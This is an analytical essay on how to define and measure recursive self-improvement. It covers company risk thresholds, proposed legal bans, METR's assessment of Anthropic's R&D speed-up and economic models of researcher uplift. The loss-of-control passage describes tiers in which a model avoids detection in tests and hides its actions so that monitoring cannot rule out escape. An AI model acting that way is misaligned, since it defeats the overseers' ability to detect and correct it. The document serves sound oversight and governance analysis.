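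This two-month limit is more concrete than OpenAI's wording, but it still has problems. Two months could mean about 350 working hours or about 1,460 calendar hours. The second is about four times as long, so AI would need two more doublings in task length to reach it, which would move the date by seven months. Long tasks are also expensive to test, because somebody has to measure how long people take to do them. The limit is also a threshold for ability, so an AI that was too expensive to use could reach it without speeding up research at all.

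One reader of the post objected that the companies should stop now, because each new model makes a later pause harder. The reply was that stopping now would be ideal, but a future threshold is easier to accept politically.

OpenAI could defend its threshold by pointing to Astra, where it acted because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. If it treated self-improvement the same way, it would act on the first credible sign of a superhuman research agent, and the waiting period would hardly matter. But its written policy doesn't commit it to doing this for self-improvement.

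### What existing laws ask for

Two sets of public rules already apply to these companies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that a company can sign to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to satisfy both.

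In the EU code, self-improvement comes under "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code leaves each company to define its own levels of risk, and OpenAI has three:

- In tier 1, the model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans.
- In tier 2, it is broadly equivalent to an expert on long and complex tasks, and it can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests.
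- In tier 3, it beats the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide what it is doing so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI names self-improvement as a source of this risk, but none of the three tiers includes a rate of progress or a share of research done by AI. A company could use thousands of tier 2 models to speed up its research tenfold and still not reach tier 3. A model could also reach tier 3 through skill and stealth without working on AI. The fivefold speed-up and the instruction to halt come from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI uses for practices that can go beyond what the law requires.

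An inspector could check whether OpenAI has published its tiers, run its tests and followed its procedures. These checks are useful, but they don't establish whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The framework's clearest numerical threshold is for harm, set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which inspectors can measure only after the incident.

### Proposed bans

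Some politicians want to forbid recursive self-improvement. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Including these traits helps because a law that applied only to superintelligence would come too late to enforce. An inspector could test a finished system for each trait if the law specified a test and a passing score for each.

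Without those scores, the same list could cover almost nothing or almost everything. The magazine Reason argued that it covers almost everything, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). A list of traits for a single system could also miss recursive self-improvement that involves several. One model might write training code, another run the experiments and a third judge the results, which would complete the loop even though no single model had all the relevant traits.

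According to the same article, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This definition is easy to apply, but it would immediately cover every leading company. It would include AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time and the code that Claude writes at Anthropic. Congress could limit the ban to AI that works with no people involved, but that would bring back the loophole that lets a company escape the ban by having a single employee approve each new model.

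At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from several countries, including China, called for a red line under which no AI system could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Requiring assistance makes this stricter than a rule about approval alone. But the scientists didn't say how much assistance is enough, so an hour a week of human advice would arguably meet the requirement.

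An enforceable ban would need to specify which research tasks AI may not do alone, or how much of the work people must still do. Companies have begun to record this kind of information. For example, Anthropic has an index of whether people or AI lead each task, and an inspector with access to the underlying logs could check a sample of the ratings. The law would also have to define oversight separately, or companies could count people's approvals of AI work as human labour.

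### Separating routine development from the real thing

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on this problem with an initial grant of $875,000. The institute wrote in its announcement that people accept recursive self-improvement as a risk but have no agreed signals for when to monitor it more closely. The aims of its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* include finding thresholds that people can act on and working out whom a company should alert, and when, if a system can change its own behaviour.

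Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* begins the series by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configurations is promising because an inspector can look at how a company has connected its systems, for instance whether an AI can start a training run or change the tests for its successor. That is much easier than estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. The threshold would become usable once the institute, developers and governments agreed on which configurations count.

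A Chinese proposal goes further into detail. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by a model's abilities and the disasters it might cause, without breaking up the loop itself. It proposes five levels, with stricter rules as AI takes over more of the loop:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
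| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and require outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment |

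The lower levels are fairly easy to apply. Automated tuning and AlphaEvolve belong in level 2, because people set the goal and a program scores the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the software around its own model, fits level 3. This small academic experiment would therefore face stricter rules than AlphaEvolve, which helps to train Gemini. That makes little sense if the aim is to limit danger. Adding a minimum amount of computing power to the criteria would fix this.

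Level 4 again depends on what "most" means. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research in August 2026, so the company would still be at level 3 by that measure. If "does" includes large pieces of work done under close human direction, more than 90% of the measured work qualifies, and Anthropic would already need a licence.

The most practical part of the proposal is a set of four "gates" that would prevent a closed loop of self-improvement. They limit what an AI may change, which resources it may use, whether it may evaluate its own work, and whether it may put a major change into effect without human approval. The limit on self-evaluation is probably the easiest to inspect. If the same system proposes a change, tests it and decides that it has passed, an inspector can see this in the company's own records, without a baseline, a forecast or a definition of "superhuman". A company could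 still comply by having one copy of a model judge another, so the rule would have to require an independent judge, with different training or a person in charge of the tests.

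## Measuring the pace of AI progress against a baseline

A threshold like Anthropic's, which requires AI progress to double its pace, is only useful if somebody can measure that pace. Measuring it requires choosing a scale and an earlier period for comparison, fitting a trend to each period, and estimating how wrong the result could be. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and when the true speedup is close to twofold, their choices can determine whether they find that the threshold has been met.

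### Choosing a scale

AI progress has no natural unit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a scale for all developers to share. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so the two measure the same thing.

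OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold speed-up greatly overstates how much faster OpenAI's models began to improve, because the figures describe models after pretraining, when they have learned to predict text but haven't yet practised tasks such as solving problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which this scale doesn't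 measure, so the earlier period looks much slower than it was.

The measurements may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the score, and the published numbers may not correct for this. The code sample is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

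Another scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is a little more than twice the old pace, because tenfold growth would take about 2.1 years at the old rate.

Revenue is a third possible measure, since customers pay for what AI can do for them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth speeds up. For example, if one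 company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks so that no single test decides the result. Epoch AI's version assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

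score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and a that best fit them all. Few models have scores on every benchmark, but the method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common as long as other models' scores link them, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

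For example, take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 12% on it, and models at 150, 170 and 190 score 50%, 88% and 98%. Each model is 20 points above the previous one on the index, but the last step adds only 10 percentage points to the score, compared with 38 for each of the others.

This makes tests a poor guide once they are nearly solved. An error of one percentage point moves the capability estimate by 0.4 points at a score of 50%, by about 1 point at 88%, and by about 6 at 98%. On a nearly solved test, a few errors in the answer key can therefore look like months of progress.

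Points on the index are equal only in the sense that any gain of 20 points multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers on this benchmark by 7.4. The formula doesn't guarantee that going from 150 to 160 takes as much research as going from 160 to 170, or that it makes as much difference to what people can do with the model. Stretching the top half of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would fit the same scores equally well, but would show a faster recent pace.

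A doubled pace on the index is therefore more convincing if it also appears on a scale with a clearer meaning, such as time horizons. Steady growth on the index has coincided with exponential growth in time horizons. If, for example, a 15-point gain has always tripled the time horizon, a 30-point gain in one year should multiply the time horizon by nine. If it doesn't, the meaning of a point has probably changed.

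### Choosing a baseline and fitting the trend

Suppose a company's index rose by 10 points in 2023, 14 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. How much faster was progress in 2026?

| Baseline | Earlier pace, in points a year | Pace in 2026 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 only | 10 | 2.8 times |
| Average of 2023 to 2025 | 14 | 2 times |
| Fastest earlier year, 2025 | 18 | 1.6 times |
| Existing acceleration, continued into 2026 | 22 | 1.3 times |

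All four answers are arithmetically correct, but only two reach 2. As the last row shows, a pace that was already rising would have kept rising without any new cause.

The baseline should end before AI contributed much to research, or it will already include part of the effect it is meant to help detect. But if it ends too early, the measured speed-up can include changes that had other causes. On the time-horizon scale, progress sped up around 2024, when companies began to put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. If the baseline ended before then, that change would be counted as part of any later speed-up.

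The result also depends on the shape of the fitted line. A common choice is two straight lines that meet where the slope changes, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used for OpenAI's loss. This can make a single jump look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds 7 more. That year's gain is 22 points, about 1.5 times the old pace, but the next year's gain is 15 again. This kind of fit, made soon after the jump, would suggest a lasting acceleration, so it helps to also try a fit that allows for a jump.

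Even if the fitted trend has the right shape, errors in both slopes make their ratio uncertain. If the old pace was 15 points a year, give or take 2, and the new pace is 28, give or take 5, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5 times.

This uncertainty also delays detection. Suppose each model's score is typically off by about 2 points, so the difference between two models is off by about 3. Over three months, a doubled pace would add fewer than 4 points, which could easily be chance. Over six months it would add 7.5, enough to be fairly confident that the pace had increased. More models would help, but only if they aren't slightly different versions of the same one.

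### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made such a measurement at Anthropic, which invited the group in while preparing to go public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the result of eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

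The assessment was fairly but not completely independent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations. METR did use free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

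METR compared recent growth in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. It found that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In about one year, Anthropic had therefore made progress that would have taken almost two years at the earlier rate.

That interval covers only the statistical error in one analysis. METR also analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The range across analyses is a better guide than the interval, because readers can't tell which analysis is right. That range makes some acceleration likely but leaves a doubling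 very uncertain.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that with only public models, one could argue for a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its tier of larger models, and no change in the pace otherwise. With the internal models included, a step alone no longer fits the data.

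A one-time jump could still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong member dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This fit the data quite well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster slope begins ten weeks after Mythos to give researchers time to use it. Two of the internal models also have the same dates as public ones, which dprkay takes as a sign that they are versions of the same models. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

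Whether the jump should count depends on what caused it. If Anthropic trained a larger model, the jump was a gain the company might not repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but a larger model could still explain the jump. As dprkay suggests, Mythos could have been on the long-run compute trend while the models around it were below that trend.

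### Why other developers change the result

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is too high an estimate of the speed-up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison with those companies misleading.

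A company could also accelerate more than the field by catching up with rivals. Suppose the best models from any company used to improve by 15 points a year and now improve by 21, which is 1.4 times as fast. A company that started the year 7.5 points behind the best models and finished level with them would have gained 28.5 points, or 1.9 times the field's old pace. Part of that gain might come from adopting methods that others had already found, which isn't recursive self-improvement. One could test for this by comparing Anthropic's distance from the best outside model at the start and end of the period.

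### What METR couldn't publish

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a judgement it called substantially uncertain. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the faster progress in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

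Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information without METR's consent, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose only the kinds of evidence involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training and forecasts for future models.

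The reason for the redactions is believable, since details of what makes research faster would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions leave the public with the weaker half of the evidence. Someone who trusts METR should therefore put more weight on its conclusion than the published chart alone can support. Still, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

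METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic also cancelled that check before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic has itself named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about the risk because it was small, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could affect the answers. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no.

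METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that could give earlier warning. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied heavily on unpublished material, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration.

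Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

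METR published its response on 5 November, the same day as its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position was also changing. That week, in the document it filed before selling shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The next day, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that it looked as if the company had already met the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

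| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 times |
| One leading indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's versions with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 or 1.69 times |

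We can't tell from these figures whether the true speed-up was above or below 2. If we treat METR's interval as a rough probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the speed-up exceeded 2. A rule that depends on a doubling should therefore specify how sure the company has to be that one has occurred. A safety rule would normally require action at a probability well below 50%, while a rule for announcing a historic event might require 95%.

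The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. If that pace was 10% faster than METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes 1.7. The lower figure favours Anthropic's view that it hadn't crossed the threshold.

The rest of the rule supports Cotra's position. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. A company that says it "may imminently meet" the threshold is already close to expecting it. METR's figures made a crossing by the autumn of 2026 plausible, but did not establish that one had been observed. There was a stronger case for counting the threshold as met based on what Anthropic should have expected.

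### Google DeepMind's steady trend

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

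Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. By that he meant AI helping to build its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report could both be right. AI's help may only have offset a slowdown, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage, and the index would then show a steady trend even if AI was contributing a good deal. The company may also have changed between the October report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of faster releases, which don't require capabilities to improve faster.

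The gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic has several possible explanations:

- *A real difference.* Anthropic may simply get more out of AI in its research. If so, the same analysis of both companies' internal models would still show the gap.
- *Different tests.* Each company uses its own index. If this explains the gap, it should shrink when both companies' models take the same new tests.
- *Different baselines.* Google DeepMind may have compared its recent progress with a period that was already fast. Using March 2024 to October 2025 for both companies would show whether this matters.
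- *Different treatment of unusual models.* Google DeepMind had an explanation for Argon's high score, while METR counted Mythos as part of Anthropic's trend. Each company should report its slope with and without such models.

The last of these needs particular attention because a company can always keep its trend steady by finding a separate cause for each model that rises above it. Argon's score should be included when measuring the pace, whatever caused it. The company can then ask how much of the change came from AI and how much from chips.

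The share of code changes that need a person isn't enough to tell whether recursive self-improvement has started. About 12% of changes at Google DeepMind apparently needed no human steering, while Anthropic's index in August rated none of its research as fully autonomous. These figures don't show that Google DeepMind is more automated, because a code change can be as small as fixing a typo, and Anthropic was rating whole research tasks.

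The two companies' speed-ups can be compared without a common scale, because each can be measured against the company's own past. Both measurements need to use the same rules for choosing the baseline, dating the models and handling outliers. An outside group with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could apply those rules at Google DeepMind too. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that the group might find some acceleration at Google DeepMind, but less than at Anthropic.

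### Signs of a bad measurement

Most of the ways this measurement fails leave some trace in the data, if the company releases enough of it.

| Problem | What it does to the result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative baseline | Makes the speed-up look larger or smaller | Moving the start or end by a few months changes the ratio a lot |
| Missing unreleased models | Hides recent progress or changes its timing | Adding internal models changes the slope |
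| Saturated tests | Hides gains, or lets a few hard tests decide the score | Most scores are near the maximum, and dropping one test moves the index by several points |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Makes scores rise faster than useful ability | The gain is smaller on new tests that the developer hasn't seen |
| One large jump | Looks like a faster trend | The slope falls back after the jump |

Delays in releasing models can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose a company finishes equally large improvements in months 0, 6 and 12. It holds the first back for six months and the second for three, and releases the third at once. The public sees new models in months 6, 9 and 12, so the improvements seem to come every three months instead of every six. Dating each model from when employees could use it, as METR did, avoids this problem. A company can also hide a real acceleration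 by keeping its best models to itself.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to detect from inside a company, because developers use their benchmarks to decide which training methods work. If a company tries twenty methods and keeps whichever scores best on the same ten tests, part of the gain will come from methods that happen to suit those tests, even if nobody cheats. An outside evaluator can keep some tests secret and compare the results. If the well-known tests show progress at twice the baseline pace and the secret ones show 1.3 times the baseline, the difference is probably due to tuning.

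METR noted that the benchmarks used for the measurement at Anthropic were already becoming saturated. METR's own tests had a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they can break the link with the baseline. If every model from 2024 scores close to zero on a test written in 2026, the test can't show how much those models differed. The comparison then depends on a few models released in between that can do some of both the old and new tests. Evaluators can strengthen the link by running those models on every new test, as long as the companies keep them available.

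## Working out how much of a speed-up is due to AI

Faster progress is a sign of recursive self-improvement only to the extent that AI caused it, and a company could measure a doubling of its progress perfectly without knowing the cause. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but readers can't see most of the evidence. They can still test a figure like that by checking other possible causes and by estimating AI's effect from what researchers get done with it.

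### Other things that could speed up progress

A factor can explain an acceleration only if the factor itself has sped up. If a company's training compute tripled every year before the acceleration and still triples every year, compute growth explains a lot of the company's progress but none of the acceleration.

| Rival cause | How to check it | What is known about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| More compute for training models | Compare its growth before and after the change of pace | METR is confident that this wasn't the cause |
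| More compute for experiments | Do the same with logs of what the research teams' chips were doing | No public figures, but a strong incentive to add it |
| More or better staff | Compare growth in research staff, and track the output of people hired before the change | METR reviewed staffing data, and its 80% leaves about a fifth for all the rival causes together |
| More money | Follow the spending, since money has to work through chips, staff or data | Revenue was growing about tenfold a year, by Todd's figures, but steady growth can't explain a change of pace |
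| A new training method or a larger model | Train small models with and without the method, and find out who came up with it | The Mythos models brought a large jump |

The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is hard to classify. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts it into almost three doublings of METR's time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. Staff take time to make use of better tools, so such a sudden jump probably came more from the model's size or training than from AI assistance. But a new training method counts as a separate cause only if people found it without much help from AI. Likewise, AI assistance would still be part of the cause if Claude wrote much of the code that made the larger model possible.

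Extra compute for experiments is a more serious alternative explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them proportionally more chips. Allowing for those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

Suppose software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles what the researchers can do and the company doubles their chips, progress doubles. AI alone would raise progress by 46%, and the chips alone by 37%. The other 17 percentage points appear only when both increase, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

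Tadepalli shows what Anthropic had a reason to do, but only the company's records could show whether it did so. AI's share of the gain also depends on what is counted as due to AI. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. But if the question is whether AI can keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips, only the 46% counts.

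### From lines of code to better models

Most public estimates of AI's effect start with something easy to count, such as lines of code, and work towards the overall pace of progress. The effect usually shrinks at each of three steps:

1. *From code to researcher uplift.* Researcher uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work to match, without AI, what they now get done with it. Coding is only part of their job, so eight times as much code doesn't make them eight times as fast.
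2. *From researcher uplift to algorithmic progress.* Researchers who work faster but have no more chips spend more of their time waiting for results.
3. *From algorithmic progress to overall capabilities.* Part of the progress comes from training compute, and that part doesn't speed up when researchers do.

Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, works out the first step for Anthropic, whose staff each merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard tool in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

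research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The other two steps come from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55 to get the effect on algorithmic progress, which turns 2.8 into about 1.8. He also assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and training compute for the rest. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code corresponds to overall progress that is about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3).

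Kwa compares the 1.8 with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, which makes the company look closer to the threshold than it was. The threshold concerns overall progress, for which the comparable figure is 1.5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's own estimate in late September was a speed-up of at least 1.5.

The calculation assumes that:

- researchers spent half their time coding before AI;
- AI speeds up nothing but coding;
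- a new line of code is worth as much as an old one;
- researchers divide their time in the way that does most for their research;
- labour has an exponent of 0.55, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before;
- algorithms account for two-thirds of progress.

Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. Changing only that assumption gives quite different results.

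| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

### How far to trust the eightfold figure

The choice of economic model matters less than one might expect. Kwa also tries a more general model in which code can be a good or a poor substitute for other kinds of research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to other work. In one such case they spend only 17% of their time coding, so to produce eight times as much code they must write it 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they might spend 83% of their time coding at 4.8 times the old speed, and the uplift is 2.91.

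These results are close because the amount of code reflects both how much AI speeds up coding and how much code researchers find worth having. The closeness is also partly luck, because the result is least sensitive to substitution when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how much time its researchers now spend coding.

In another version, AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick chart, far more than high-stakes code, such as the software that runs a large training job. The uplift is then between 2.3 and 2.7.

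All these models would be wrong if eight times as many lines didn't mean eight times as much useful code. AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for length, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is barely useful, the simple model gives an uplift of 1.6.

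Kwa doubts that wordiness could account for more than about a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain much of it. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The true figure could be higher, because AI helps with more than coding. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 in the simple model would rise to 3.2.

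### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra does the calculation in the other direction. She starts from METR's finding, takes AI to have roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, and asks how much faster researchers must be working:

1. Training compute grows no faster than before, so better algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they used to provide two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they provided half, three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
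2. Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. If that compute also grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, it would have to be about 10.

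An uplift of 10 means that every researcher thinks, reads, types and talks ten times as fast, which is worth far more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent on labour, which Cotra sets at 0.5. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the uplift needed to double overall progress if algorithms provide two-thirds of it. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

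| Exponent on labour | Researcher uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

A low exponent means that a shortage of chips holds researchers back, so the long-running dispute about compute bottlenecks matters here too.

Much of the gap between the uplift of about 3 from counting code and the uplift of about 10 from working backwards comes from the assumptions. Working backwards gives a required uplift of only 3.7, again before allowing for harder ideas, if the exponent is 0.55 and AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report. Counting code gives 3.6 if AI makes other work 1.3 times as fast and code output had reached ten times the old level by the end of June, as Kwa thinks it may have.

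That near match is weak evidence for an uplift of 3.6 or 3.7, because changing one assumption can change either number by a factor of two, and the two figures describe different months. But the public figures are at least compatible with AI having caused most of the acceleration.

### What Anthropic's own report shows

Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, contains the most detailed public evidence of what AI does inside a leading company. Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The report also includes evidence about research, where a speed-up would matter more.

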